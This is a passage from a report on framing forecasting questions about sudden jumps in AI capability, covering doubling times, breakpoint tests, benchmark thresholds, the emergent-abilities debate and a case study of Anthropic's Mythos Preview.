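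On the fourth measure, WeirdML V2, a set of unusual programming tasks, a single straight line predicted best. Models get only five attempts at each task and no outside tools, a setup developers have not trained them for. But the series has only about a year of data from before reasoning models, so the test might have missed a real break. The three measures on which progress did speed up concentrate on mathematics and programming, where a computer can check answers and developers can train models on the results. People writing questions about AI in general should not assume that other skills sped up as well.

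### Three doubling times for one series

METR's time horizons pose the same problem in a different unit. If horizons grow exponentially, the doubling time is the natural measure of pace, and a shorter one means faster progress. In *Time Horizon 1.1*, published in January 2026, METR estimated a doubling time of about 196 days for data since 2019, 131 days for data since 2023, and 89 days for data since 2024.

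The table shows what each figure implies for a hypothetical frontier model with a horizon of four hours. The last column applies the previous section's method to a new record of 28 hours set exactly a year later.

| Data since | Doubling time | Growth in a year | Four-hour horizon a year later | A result of 28 hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 196 days | 3.6 times | 15 hours | 6 months ahead of trend |
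| 2023 | 131 days | 6.9 times | 28 hours | On trend |
| 2024 | 89 days | 17 times | 69 hours | 4 months behind trend |

The same result could count as a jump, ordinary progress or a disappointment, depending on when the baseline starts. A long baseline includes more models, but some come from an older period when progress may have been slower. A short baseline follows the latest pace but includes fewer models, and forecasters using it can mistake a temporary burst for a lasting trend.

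Estimates of METR's slope ratio vary just as widely. Ho and colleagues cite METR's original study, which found that the doubling time may have fallen from seven months to four in 2024, a ratio of 1.75. Epoch AI finds an acceleration of 40%, a ratio of 1.4, and dates it to October 2024. Dividing the doubling time since 2019 (196 days) by the doubling time since 2024 (89 days) gives 2.2. Comparing the periods before and after 2024 would give a larger ratio, because the 196-day figure includes the models released since 2024, which shorten it.

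The faster pace may also have been temporary. In the forum discussion *METR Time Horizons*, one commenter looks at the horizons for 80% success and sees stagnation after GPT-4, rapid improvement while developers scaled up a new kind of training, and a return to the earlier slope after OpenAI's o3 model of April 2025. By this report's definitions, that would be a jump spread over some months. The commenter judged this by eye and did not fit a curve, but the possibility of a temporary speedup is why a question about a lasting change needs a minimum duration.

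### Searching for a break without inventing one

Statisticians have a standard way to deal with false alarms from searching for a breakpoint. In October 2026, Jaffe and Sherburn applied it in *TasteVal* to a benchmark of "experimental research taste", the skill of choosing useful experiments and drawing sound conclusions from them. A model proposes experiments for eight AI research problems, and a second, fixed AI system writes and runs the code. Each attempt gets 40 hours on one graphics processor. Jaffe and Sherburn compare the models with the best human attempt on each problem, from a group of 24 experts who worked under the same limits.

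The same attempts receive two scores. The compute multiplier measures speed. If the expert needed 40 hours of computation to reach a result and a model needs 20, the model's multiplier is 2. The performance multiplier measures the quality of the final result, however long it took, on a scale where a deliberately weak solution scores 0 and the expert's solution scores 1.

The test, known as a Chow test, asks whether two separate lines fit the data so much better than one that chance is an unlikely explanation. For *n* models, its statistic is

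*F* = ((*S*₁ − *S*₂)/2) / (*S*₂/(*n* − 4)).

*S*₁ is the sum of squared errors around a single line, and *S*₂ is the sum around two lines, one for each period. A large *F* means that using two lines instead of one removes much of the error. Jaffe and Sherburn calculate *F* for a break at every release date that leaves at least three models on each side, and keep the largest value.

The largest of many *F* values will often be high even if nothing has changed, so the usual statistical tables don't apply. Jaffe and Sherburn instead created 3,000 artificial series with no break by reshuffling the scatter around the single line, and repeated the entire search on each. The *p*-value is the share of these series whose largest *F* is at least as high as the largest *F* in the real data.

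| | Compute multiplier | Performance multiplier |
|---|---|---|
| Largest *F* | 26.5 | 7.2 |
| *p*-value | Below 0.001 | 0.12 |
| Doubling time before December 2025 | 14.0 months | 14.6 months throughout |
| Doubling time since then | 3.0 months | 14.6 months throughout |

Both searches pointed to 11 December 2025, the release date of GPT-5.2, but only the first break was significant after correcting for the search over dates. The second search gave an *F* of 7.2 with 17 models. If someone had named that date in advance, the *p*-value would have been about 0.008 under the usual assumptions, which would have counted as strong evidence. But when all the dates are searched, about one in eight series without a break produces an *F* at least that large.

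A question that requires a *p*-value below 0.05 from this procedure should have a false-alarm rate of around 5%, if the artificial series resemble real progress without a break. In the earlier example, the chance that a YES reflects a real doubling would rise from 21% to 67%. However, the test may miss real breaks when there are few models. The test did not find a break in the performance multiplier, but this does not show that none occurred.

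If an expert spends many hours on the last small gains, a model that is only slightly better can reach the same level far sooner. Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Opus 5.5 finished with results worth 1.01 and 1.14 times the expert's, a modest difference, but their compute multipliers were 0.84 and 2.30. A forecaster interested in how fast AI might speed up research would care about the compute multiplier, while one interested in the quality of the results would prefer to compare the final results. The question "Has research taste accelerated?" doesn't specify which measure to use, so the resolver would have to choose.

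The break in the compute multiplier survived most of the checks that Jaffe and Sherburn ran. When they dropped the two newest models, 82% of resampled datasets still showed it, and in every other check at least 91% did. Its date is less certain. The break fell at GPT-5.2 in 48% of resampled datasets and at GPT-5.4, from March 2026, in another 20%. A question about whether a break occurred "in 2025" could therefore resolve yes or no even when the evidence clearly supports a break. The doubling time before the break is also uncertain, with a 95% interval of 6.6 to 54 months, because only six of the fitted models came out before GPT-5.2.

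General progress did not change pace when the trend in the compute multiplier changed. Epoch AI finds that the ECI frontier rose in a straight line from September 2024 to June 2026, a period that includes the change. Two questions about "the pace of AI progress" in that period could therefore correctly resolve in different ways if one used the ECI and the other used the compute multiplier.

### An S-curve instead of an exponential

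All these tests compare faster progress with steady progress. Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026), in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, argue that an S-curve that is about to flatten fits METR's data just as well. An S-curve looks exponential at first, grows fastest at its inflection point, and then levels off towards a ceiling. METR had considered such a curve and found an inflection point far in the future. Ge and colleagues fitted one to METR's 15 frontier models, released up to November 2025, and found an inflection point on 6 June 2025.

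Ge and colleagues' S-curve had a mean squared error of 27, against 340 for METR's exponential, but they acknowledge that the comparison gives the S-curve an advantage. They measured errors in task length, so the few most recent models, which have by far the longest horizons, get most of the weight. METR fits the logarithm of the horizon, so an error of half the horizon counts equally whether the horizon is one minute or three hours. The S-curve also has an extra adjustable parameter, and neither curve was tested on models left out of the fit.

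Ge and colleagues suggest another reason progress might have looked exponential so far. They treat a model's horizon as the product of its basic ability and a boost from reasoning, each of which follows its own S-curve. When one curve flattens, the next can keep the horizon rising. They prove that a product of staggered S-curves grows roughly exponentially at first and levels off once the last one has passed its inflection point. In their fit, basic ability passed that point in November 2024 and reasoning was projected to pass it on 6 June 2026. The combined curve stays close to METR's exponential until about July 2026 and then flattens, unless a new breakthrough starts another curve.

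Later results are strong evidence against the single S-curve. Such a curve reaches half its ceiling at its inflection point. GPT-5 was released two months after that point and has a horizon of about three hours, by a conversion that Ho and colleagues derived from capability scores, so the ceiling should be at most about six hours. Globaia, a website that summarises METR's series, puts the longest horizon in April 2026 at roughly 17 hours. METR considers values above 16 hours less reliable and had revised its tasks by then, but neither caveat comes close to explaining a result almost three times the ceiling.

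The two-part curve also forecast poorly, though its main prediction is still unresolved. Until July 2026, it was supposed to follow METR's exponential trend, which at the time doubled every seven months. Starting from three hours in August 2025, that pace gives about six and a half hours in April 2026, so progress was faster than both the plateau theory and the trend it was meant to replace had predicted. The curve was due to flatten only after July, and by then METR's tasks were too short to measure a plateau well. *TasteVal* includes later models, and its compute multiplier rose from 0.59 for GPT-5.6 Sol, released in July, to 2.30 for Claude Opus 5.5. This rise doesn't suggest a plateau, but it concerns one research skill rather than the task lengths that Ge and colleagues modelled.

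An S-curve would be a problematic baseline for a question about a jump, even if it fitted well. A curve with a six-hour ceiling never reaches 17 hours, so a 17-hour result could not be described as any finite number of months ahead of trend. With METR's seven-month doubling time, the same result would be about ten months ahead.

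## One model, several verdicts: Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026

On 7 April 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview and limited access to selected organisations, which would use it to find and fix software weaknesses. Estimates of its lead over the trend range from under one month to ten months, mainly because analysts used different benchmarks and compared the model with different predecessors. Anthropic applied the two-line test from the previous section, then examined whether AI had caused the faster progress.

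### Anthropic's private index

A system card is a developer's report on a new model's abilities and safety tests. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Mythos Preview introduced a private version of the ECI, the Anthropic ECI (AECI). It uses results from about 300 models, mostly from Epoch AI's public data, and hundreds of benchmarks, mostly Anthropic's own. Because only a few models and benchmarks link the public and private results, AECI and ECI scores are not directly comparable, although both scales set Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130.

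Outsiders cannot recalculate the index without the private results. In April they did not even have a list of scores, so *Predicting Time Horizon from Anthropic's Internal ECI* uses values read off a chart.

Mythos Preview's score was also uncertain because most of the benchmarks were too easy for it. On a benchmark with a slope of 3, an improvement that raises one model's score from 50% to 73% raises a stronger model's score from 95% to only 98%. By the previous section's conversion, that improvement is worth about 8 ECI points, roughly the distance between Mythos Preview and its predecessor, Claude Opus 4.6, on Anthropic's chart. A few faulty questions can therefore greatly change the estimated capability of a model that scores near the top of a benchmark.

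Anthropic ran the two-line test on its own frontier models. It tried a breakpoint at each of the three models before Mythos Preview and got slope ratios between 1.86 and 4.3. Progress sped up from 15.5 to 28.8 points a year with the breakpoint at Claude Opus 4.5 (a ratio of 1.86), and from 15.7 to 67.4 with the breakpoint at Opus 4.6 (a ratio of 4.3). If the threshold is 2, as in Ho and colleagues' test, the question resolves NO with the Opus 4.5 breakpoint and YES with the Opus 4.6 breakpoint.

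The higher ratio depends on a single new model and the two-month gap after Anthropic released Opus 4.6 on 5 February. If Anthropic had announced the new model four months after Opus 4.6 instead of two, the later slope would have roughly halved, and the ratio would have been about 2.1.

To test the result, Anthropic removed groups of benchmarks and models, and found that the slope ratio stayed relatively stable. It also recalculated the index 100 times, each time with a random 80% of the benchmarks, to estimate the uncertainty in each score. Resampling shows how much a score depends on particular benchmarks, but it cannot reveal a bias that the whole collection shares. Anthropic says its greatest uncertainty is the selection of benchmarks.

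In a walk-forward analysis, Anthropic refitted the index as of each earlier release date, using only the data available then. It did this to check whether every new model looks like a trend break at release, before later results correct its score. Anthropic gives no figures from the analysis, so readers cannot tell how often earlier models wrongly looked like trend breaks.

### Did AI cause the bend?

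Anthropic's safety policy sets a risk threshold at AI doubling the pace of progress. Anthropic accepted that its trend had bent upwards, but gave four reasons for concluding that AI had not doubled the pace.

The most direct evidence came from interviews with the people behind the advances that Anthropic could identify. Anthropic concluded that they had made these advances without significant help from the AI models of the time. It acknowledges that this is the evidence it can least substantiate in public, because the details are commercially sensitive. It gave outside reviewers more information, but the external results in the card concern what the model can do, not who made the advances. The public therefore has to trust Anthropic's account, even though the company has an interest in staying below its own threshold.

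Anthropic also argues that the slope can't show whether Mythos Preview speeds up research, because any AI help in building it came from older models. Its own effect would appear only in its successors. The argument is sound but narrow, because if Opus 4.6 had doubled the pace of research, Anthropic's AI would still have crossed the threshold, just one model earlier. The argument also implies that if Mythos Preview greatly accelerated research, later models should pull further and further away from the old trend, which outsiders can check.

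The third reason concerns productivity. In an informal poll, Anthropic's technical staff estimated that Mythos Preview made them about four times as productive as they would be without AI. Research as a whole speeds up by less, because researchers also need computing power to test their ideas at scale. Anthropic estimates that the overall speed-up is less than twofold, and says that doubling the pace of research would take a productivity gain roughly ten times larger, or about 40-fold.

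This conclusion depends on how productivity converts into progress. Suppose that the overall speed-up equals *u*^ε, where *u* is the productivity gain and ε measures how strongly progress responds to it. If a 40-fold gain is needed to double the pace of progress, ε is about 0.19, and a fourfold gain makes progress only 1.3 times as fast. The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt estimates that a fourfold gain would make progress about 1.75 times as fast, which implies an ε of about 0.40. A 5.6-fold gain would then be enough to double the pace of progress.

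Both estimates are below the threshold, but Greenblatt's is much closer to it. The fourfold figure may be too high. METR suspects that staff overestimated their gains, as it says in a comment Anthropic printed in the later system card for Claude Mythos 5.1. A smaller gain would support Anthropic's conclusion whichever value of ε is right.

Anthropic investigated several early claims that Mythos Preview had made a major research contribution on its own. The contributions were real, but smaller than people had first thought or of a different kind. In some cases, the model had reliably carried out a plan that a human had specified. Anthropic notes that it focused on positive claims, so this check could expose exaggerated contributions but would miss overlooked ones.

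Anthropic describes these reasons as independent, but the interviews and the follow-up of early claims both depend on employees' judgement of who did what. The four reasons matter only for a question about the cause, not for one about whether Mythos Preview was a jump. A question about the cause would also have to specify whose account counts.

### From points to months

Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.7 to the public on 16 April and conceded that it was weaker than Mythos Preview, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases Claude Opus 4.7, concedes it trails unreleased Mythos* (2026). Anthropic also compared both models with a trend line through its record-setting models up to Opus 4.6. The line rose by 13.6 AECI points a year. Mythos Preview was 5.8 points above it, or about five months ahead, while Opus 4.7 was 1.0 point above it, or less than one month ahead. A forecasting question that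 required a public release would therefore have excluded Mythos Preview and counted Opus 4.7, which was much closer to the trend.

The five-month lead is uncertain. In June, Anthropic gave Mythos Preview's score a 95% interval from 2.7 points below to 3.9 points above. Applying that interval to the 5.8-point lead gives a range of about three to nine months.

The scores on Anthropic's chart suggest a jump of about four months. They rise from about 153 for Opus 4.6 to about 161 for Mythos Preview, which is six months of progress at the old pace, and AI Impacts' formula subtracts the two months of progress that would have happened anyway. The highest slope ratio seems to imply a larger jump. At 4.3 times the old pace, the two months after Opus 4.6 would contain 8.6 months of progress, so the same formula gives a jump of 6.6 months.

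The lead shrinks further on the public ECI. *How good is Mythos?*, an essay from May 2026, uses the benchmarks shared by Anthropic and Epoch AI to estimate the model's public score at 160.35, about one month ahead of trend. When the essay replaces a flawed programming benchmark and adds some missing ones, the lead grows to two months.

The difference is partly because Anthropic's trend line includes only its own models, while the public trend also includes its competitors' models. A company can far exceed its own trend and still be only slightly ahead of the field. The choice of benchmarks also contributes. Opus 4.6 scores 155.2 on the public ECI but only about 152.5 on Anthropic's index, which makes the gap between it and Mythos Preview larger on Anthropic's scale. The technology writer Ramez Naam converted Anthropic's scores to the public scale and found a less impressive result, but he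 had a Claude model do the conversion, and at least one score on his chart doesn't seem to match the public figure.

Individual benchmarks can exaggerate the jump. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 programming problems, Mythos Preview scored 93.9%, ten months ahead of trend. The best score had barely moved for nearly a year before that, so the slow trend made the lead longer. In February, OpenAI had found that at least 16.4% of the problems were faulty, many because the tests rejected correct answers. A model should therefore struggle to score much above 84% without luck or some memory of the answers. On SWE-bench Pro, a better benchmark, the lead was about three months.

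Analysts also disagreed about how far ahead the model was at breaking into computer systems, its best-known skill. *How good is Mythos?* pooled several cybersecurity tests and estimated a lead of 0.75 months. A month later, Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) combined about fifteen benchmarks, most of which test whether a model can exploit a known weakness, and found a lead of about seven months.

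Much of this disagreement may come from the evidence available at the time. Some of the early results came from a weaker, unfinished version of Mythos Preview, while Epoch AI's figure is for the version that Anthropic's partners received in April. On CyberGym, Mythos Preview scored 83.1% and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 81.8%, which *How good is Mythos?* treats as its strongest evidence against a large jump. Epoch AI considers that benchmark essentially saturated. New and harder benchmarks had also appeared. On one of them, ExploitBench, Mythos Preview completed an average of 9.9 of the 16 steps towards a full attack, compared with 3.7 for Opus 4.7, according to Anthropic. A question that resolved in May could therefore have resolved differently in June, even though the model had not changed.

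Even the seven-month figure doesn't cover all of cybersecurity. Epoch AI found less evidence of a leap in AI's ability to discover unknown weaknesses. The number of serious weaknesses recorded at 21 organisations was 142% above its 2025 level in April and 262% above it in May. But Anthropic's programme for its partners included up to $100 million of free use, so the organisations may have found more because they searched more. Forecasters couldn't have used a question that counted recorded weaknesses to tell whether the increase came from better AI or more searching.

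The table collects the main estimates. The ranges come from different methods and levels of confidence.

| Measure | Months ahead of trend | Range |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 10 | Not given |
| Epoch AI's cybersecurity index | 7 | 3 to 13 |
| Anthropic's index | 5 | 3 to 9 |
| SWE-bench Pro | 3 | Not given |
| Public ECI, with changed benchmarks | 2 | 0.3 to 4.5 |
| Public ECI, as reconstructed | 1 | −1 to 3.7 |
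| Pooled cybersecurity tests, May | 0.75 | Up to 2.6 |

The release date affects every row. *How good is Mythos?* notes that it dates other models from their general release but Mythos Preview from its announcement. Each month's delay in a model's release date shortens its lead by a month. If Mythos Preview had reached the public on 9 June with the same score, its five-month lead on Anthropic's index would have been about three months.

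### Did the faster pace last?

Later models allow a check on Anthropic's claim that Mythos Preview had not started a lasting acceleration. Claude Opus 4.8 scored 155.5, between Opus 4.7 and Mythos Preview, so it did not extend Anthropic's frontier. Claude Mythos 5, released on 9 June, extended it to 161.3 by Anthropic's calculation, which put the best version of Mythos Preview at 158.9.

That gain of 2.4 points in nine weeks equals about 14 points a year, almost exactly the old pace. Mythos 5 was as far above the old trend line as Mythos Preview had been, which Anthropic took as evidence against self-reinforcing acceleration. METR tested Mythos 5 before its release and also considered the model roughly on trend, though METR relied partly on information from Anthropic.

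Claude Opus 5 followed in July with a score of 162.1. It was the first Opus model to rise above the old trend, which Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8 had both matched. Anthropic did not see a further change in slope, but called the picture "not conclusive".

By the time of Mythos 5.1, in September, Anthropic was more definite, describing Mythos Preview's gain as a "one-time event" that had raised the whole trend line without permanently speeding up progress. In that month's calculation, Mythos 5 scored 159.5, Opus 5 scored 160.7 and Mythos 5.1 scored 162.0. The frontier therefore rose by 2.5 points in twelve weeks, a rate of about 11 points a year.

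Anthropic reports that the gap above the old line stayed about the same between April and September. If Mythos Preview had marked a lasting doubling of the pace, the gap would have grown by another 5.5 points. Mythos 5.1's 95% interval extends 7 points above its score, so that model alone could not rule out a doubling, but the point estimates for all three later models suggest a return to the old pace. By this report's definitions, Mythos Preview was a jump on Anthropic's index but not a trend break. The slope ratio of 4.3 would have been misleading evidence of a lasting change.

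The evidence still comes from an index that Anthropic controls and revises. Between July and September, Opus 5's score fell from 162.1 to 160.7 because Anthropic updated the data, a difference equal to more than a month of progress.

Anthropic also has some discretion over which models count as its frontier. In July, it left Opus 5 out of the slope calculation because the model's score, though nominally higher, was statistically indistinguishable from that of Mythos 5. In September, however, it described Opus 5 as its previous frontier. Resolution criteria based on this index would have to specify the edition of the scores and the rule for including a model.

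### Four questions about the same release

Suppose someone had written the following four questions in March 2026. Each could be read as asking whether Anthropic would make a sudden advance, but they would not all have resolved the same way.

| Question | Outcome | Deciding evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Will Anthropic announce a model before 1 May that is at least four months ahead of its own trend on its internal index? | YES | Mythos Preview was about five months ahead. |
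| Will Anthropic announce a model before 1 May that is at least four months ahead of trend on the public ECI? | NO, if a reconstructed score counts | The estimates for Mythos Preview are one to two months. |
| Will Anthropic's slope ratio be at least 2 on 1 May? | Disputed | The ratio was 1.86 at one breakpoint and 4.3 at another. |
| Will Anthropic conclude by 1 October that AI has doubled its pace of progress? | NO | Anthropic found no sustained doubling caused by AI, partly on evidence it has not published. |

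## Thresholds on benchmarks and task lists

The most common substitute for the word "significant" is a threshold, meaning a score on a named benchmark that an AI system has to reach, or a list of tasks it has to complete, by a fixed date. Forecasters can understand a threshold quickly, and the resolver doesn't have to fit a trend. But steady progress can look like a jump on one scale and not on another, and a test chosen today may have changed or fallen out of use by the deadline.

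### How a scale can create or hide a jump

Suppose a model completes a 20-step task only if it gets every step right. If it gets each step right with probability *p*, independently of the others, it completes the task with probability *p*²⁰. In this invented example, accuracy per step rises by 5 percentage points a year.

| Year | Accuracy per step | Success on the 20-step task | Task length with 50% success |
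|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 80% | 1% | 3 steps |
| 1 | 85% | 4% | 4 steps |
| 2 | 90% | 12% | 7 steps |
| 3 | 95% | 36% | 14 steps |

Success on the whole task rises by 3 points, then 8, then 24. With a linear baseline, the last gain is a jump of 3.3 years by AI Impacts' formula. The same formula gives no jump when applied to accuracy per step. Using an exponential baseline for whole-task success also removes the jump, and puts the year-3 result about a month behind trend.

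The last column is a simple version of a time horizon, with length counted in steps instead of hours. It equals ln 0.5 / ln *p*, which is roughly 0.7/(1 − *p*) when *p* is close to 1, so halving the error rate doubles the length of task a model can manage. If accuracy per step rises from 99% to 99.5%, the length rises from 69 to 138 steps, while the score on a benchmark of single steps rises by only half a percentage point. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) uses this relationship to argue that short tests can make further investment in AI look less worthwhile than it is. The formula is only a guide, because real models become more or less accurate during a long task and sometimes correct their own mistakes.

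An all-or-nothing score can also hide a jump. If accuracy per step jumped from 50% to 70%, success on the 20-step task would rise from about 0.0001% to 0.08%, and a model would almost certainly score zero on a test of 100 such tasks both before and after the jump. Even the model in year 0 of the table, with a true success rate just above 1%, would score zero on 31% of such tests.

Mixing easy and hard problems can have a similar effect. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) warns that the combined score can appear to have a threshold even when progress on each group is smoother.

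Both scales are valid, and which is better depends on the question. The all-or-nothing score is better for a question about usefulness, because a company that needs all 20 steps done correctly gets far more from the year-3 model than from its predecessor, however smoothly accuracy per step has improved. Accuracy per step is better for a question about whether forecasters should have been surprised, because it would have let them see the change coming.

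### The dispute over emergent abilities

AI researchers have argued over this effect since *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) defined an ability as emergent if larger models have it and smaller ones do not. Under this definition, nobody could have predicted the ability by extrapolating from the smaller models. In arithmetic, one of the paper's examples, OpenAI's GPT-3 models scored close to zero across a wide range of sizes, then improved sharply at 13 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers that a model learns in training. Google's LaMDA models needed 68 billion.

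Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo replied in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023) that researchers' choice of metric had created most of these jumps. Their argument follows the 20-step calculation, with digits or words in place of steps. If an answer counts only when every part is correct, smooth progress on the parts produces a sharp rise in the score.

Counting only fully correct answers can make progress appear to accelerate, as it does in three-digit addition. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (Berti, Giorgi and Kasneci, 2025) reports that models with 6 billion, 13 billion and 175 billion parameters got 1%, 8% and 80% of sums right. If each answer has three digits and a model is equally likely to get each one right, its accuracy per digit is 22%, 43% and 93%. Accuracy on whole sums rises by 21 percentage points per tenfold increase in size between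 the first two models, and by 64 between the last two. Accuracy per digit rises by 64 points and then by 44, so the apparent acceleration disappears.

Wei and colleagues had already warned that exact-match scoring could make gradual gains look sudden. They thought this explanation was incomplete because they also saw jumps on multiple-choice tests, which don't require a long answer to be entirely correct. Schaeffer and colleagues counter that multiple-choice scoring also has a threshold. On a question with two options, a model that raises its probability for the right answer from 49% to 51% goes from no credit to full credit.

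In BIG-Bench, a large collection of language tests, more than 92% of the claimed emergent abilities appeared under just these two kinds of scoring. Schaeffer and colleagues also rescored existing answers. GPT-3's arithmetic improved smoothly when they counted how many digits or symbols were wrong, and LaMDA's jumps disappeared when they gave credit for the probability the model assigned to the right option.

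Berti and colleagues object that counting wrong symbols is a poor measure of arithmetic. A model that answers 2724 instead of 9724 has only one wrong symbol, but its answer is off by 7,000. They also consider Schaeffer and colleagues' test for emergence too strict. The test divides the total improvement across model sizes by a typical step between neighbouring sizes, and requires a result above 100. Four models scoring 5%, 10%, 20% and 90% would get only 8.5, although most people would call the last step a jump.

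Newer experiments show that the choice of metric cannot explain every jump. Berti and colleagues describe work by Du and co-authors in which jumps on two knowledge tests remained under smoother scoring, and work by Gu and co-authors that found sharp transitions in a model's prediction error, which has no pass mark. *Generalization Dynamics of LM Pre-training* (2026) reports that models switch abruptly between kinds of behaviour during training, also under smooth scoring. The models' results on ten common datasets stayed stable throughout, so a question based on standard benchmarks could miss such switches.

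Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, suggest an explanation that partly supports each side. They trained many copies of the same model that differed only in their random starting point. In one experiment, they partly reset a small language model and retrained it 80 times on text that was 10% multiple-choice questions. Some copies learned to answer in the required format and others scored close to zero, with few in between. The two groups remained visible when the researchers measured prediction error instead of accuracy.

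In experiments with addition, the share of separately trained copies of a model that succeeded mostly rose gradually with model size, while the most common result jumped. Developers can rarely afford to train a large model more than once, so they see only one of the possible results. A forecaster who accepts this account should estimate how likely the next training run is to succeed, rather than expect the ability to appear at a fixed size.

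*Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (2026) finds the same randomness over the course of training, in models with up to 410 million parameters. All these models are tiny by current standards, so it is uncertain how well the finding applies to frontier models.

Berti and colleagues report that Sun and Wang analysed more than 5,000 model results on twelve benchmarks and found no sharp transition on any of them. This is compatible with Zhao and colleagues' account, because averaging over thousands of models would smooth out jumps in individual ones.

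*Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) concludes that the choice of metric explains some reported jumps but not all. It adds that a model's internal mechanism can develop gradually before its behaviour changes suddenly. Such a mechanism might one day give forecasters warning of a jump, but so far researchers have nearly always identified the signs afterwards, by examining saved versions of the model.

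The dispute is about jumps as models grow or train for longer, whereas forecasting questions are about jumps over calendar time. Even if an ability improves smoothly with model size, it can jump in a given month if a developer releases a model ten times larger than any before it. An ability that is not emergent in Wei and colleagues' sense may therefore still arrive suddenly.

### How a fixed threshold fails

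Even on a well-chosen scale, a threshold can fail because the test changes. FrontierMath is Epoch AI's collection of very hard mathematics problems, and its top tier originally had 50 problems. In June 2026, Epoch AI published a corrected version of that tier, *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*, with 43 problems. The update addressed errors in 42% of all FrontierMath problems.

If a question had required an AI to solve 45 of the top-tier problems, the corrected set would make that impossible, because it has only 43. A percentage threshold could still be used, but it would mean something different. If a model had solved 20 of the original 50 problems, none of them among the seven removed, its score would rise from 40% to 47% without any improvement in the model.

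A model's harness, the software that passes it information and carries out its actions, can matter more than the choice of threshold. ARC-AGI-3 tests whether a system can work out how to succeed in unfamiliar interactive environments. On 3 September 2026, the ARC Prize Foundation reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on it with the foundation's standard harness and 99.9% with a harness that used memory-management features designed by OpenAI.

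The foundation treats the lower score as the one to compare with other models. A question on whether any AI would score 90% on ARC-AGI-3 by the end of September would have had two official results, one on each side of the threshold. The scores differ by 37 points, far more than the gap that most questions about a jump would be designed to detect.

The rule for scoring a model's attempts can have an even larger effect. METR's estimates of the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, published in June 2026, were 11.3 hours, 71 hours or more than 270 hours, depending on the scoring rule. Even at METR's fastest doubling time, 89 days, going from the lowest figure to the highest would take more than 13 months. METR did not consider these figures robust. The answer to a question with a 24-hour threshold would therefore have depended on the scoring rule, which few question writers would have thought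 to specify.

A benchmark can also lose credibility while scores on it keep rising. In February 2026, OpenAI audited SWE-bench Verified and found that, besides the faulty problems already described, leading models had seen some of the problems in training. OpenAI said the benchmark was no longer a useful measure of programming ability.

In September, Epoch AI rated the benchmark "Flawed". A 2025 question with a 90% threshold would still have resolved YES in April 2026, based on Claude Mythos Preview's score. That resolution would be misleading if the asker wanted to know about programming ability.

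Finally, someone has to run the test. One question asked when a program would play the game *Angry Birds* better than any human. The outcome depended mainly on whether a capable team would enter the yearly contest, rather than on progress in physical reasoning, the question's apparent subject. The contest attracted so little interest that its results declined in some years.

### The "weakly general AI" question

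One of the most widely used forecasts of advanced AI comes from a Metaculus question based on tests that few people now have a reason to run. The question opened in January 2020, and about 1,700 people had made forecasts by October 2025. Its original wording, in *When will the first Artificial General Intelligence system be devised*, required a single system to meet four conditions. Metaculus later renamed the system "weakly general AI".

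The language condition is the easiest to check. The system must score at least 90% on a robust version of the Winograd Schema Challenge (the pronoun test from the 2018 question), such as WinoGrande. Ho and colleagues' formula, with a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1 for WinoGrande, predicts a score of 83% for GPT-4 and 93% for GPT-5. These are fitted values, not test results, but they suggest that leading models passed the threshold by August 2025, when WinoGrande was already too easy to distinguish between them.

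The mathematics condition requires a score at the 75th percentile of students (600 in 2016) on the SAT, an American university entrance exam, using images of the exam pages. AI models can probably reach this score, since Berti and colleagues report that OpenAI's o3 model scored 87.7% on PhD-level science questions. But the original criteria also required the training data to contain fewer than ten SAT exams, which an outsider could hardly verify because developers seldom publish their training data. Later versions of the criteria omit this limit, so the condition is easier to meet, and early and late forecasters were answering slightly different questions.

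The conversation condition is a Turing test, in which judges exchange messages with a person and a machine and try to tell them apart. The system has to pass reliably at the level of the Loebner Silver Prize, an award for a text-only test. Judges in past contests had asked Winograd-style questions, so the site's administrators interpreted the condition as an adversarial test with reasonably well-informed judges. *On the Loebner Silver Prize (a Turing test)* (2023) argues that this condition is the hardest of the four because nobody is trying to expose the system in the other three. It also takes the most work to stage, since someone has to recruit judges and human competitors.

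The last condition requires the system to learn to explore all 24 rooms of the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge* with the equivalent of less than 100 hours of play, using only the screen and the standard controls. Some people who follow the question think a current model could do this with modest extra training, but they knew of no developer that had tried. A developer would gain little from trying, since the game stopped being a leading test of AI years ago.

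The system also has to be "unified", so a developer cannot connect four specialised programs and submit the result. For example, the same system must be able to explain its reasoning on an SAT problem. This requirement still leaves a loophole. A forum comment, *None of these indicators actually imply that the “AGI” meeting them*, gives the example of a developer who trains GPT-5 further on SAT mathematics, Winograd-style questions and *Montezuma's Revenge*. The result would count as unified because it would be one network that could explain its answers. But the extra training would probably make it worse at unrelated tasks, and few people would call it more general than the original.

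On Manifold's version of the question, *Will we reach "weak AGI" by the end of 2025?*, one trader bet NO because of *Montezuma's Revenge* and the unified-system clause. When the market opened, the Metaculus median was 18 October 2025. That date passed without a resolution, even though models had improved a great deal since 2020.

The criteria accept a "confident credible statement" by the developers that their system meets the conditions in place of a demonstration, and the question's author and two experts settle any dispute. A developer could therefore resolve the question without running the tests, but it would have to be interested enough in a list from 2020 to make such a statement.

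### Why the median moved later

Metaculus also has a question with stricter conditions, about the first "general AI system". According to Manifold's *When will the first general AI system be devised*, which copies the Metaculus criteria, the system must pass a two-hour adversarial Turing test with text, images and audio. The table shows how the medians of the two Metaculus questions moved. The February 2025 figures are from Metaculus, the March 2026 figure is from Longterm Wiki, and the July 2026 figures are from Metaculus's list of questions.

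| Date of the forecast | Weakly general AI | General AI |
|---|---|---|
| February 2025 | October 2027 | July 2032 |
| August 2025 | April 2027 | No figure |
| October 2025 | October 2027 | June 2033 |
| March 2026 | No figure | September 2032 |
| July 2026 | August 2028 | October 2032 |

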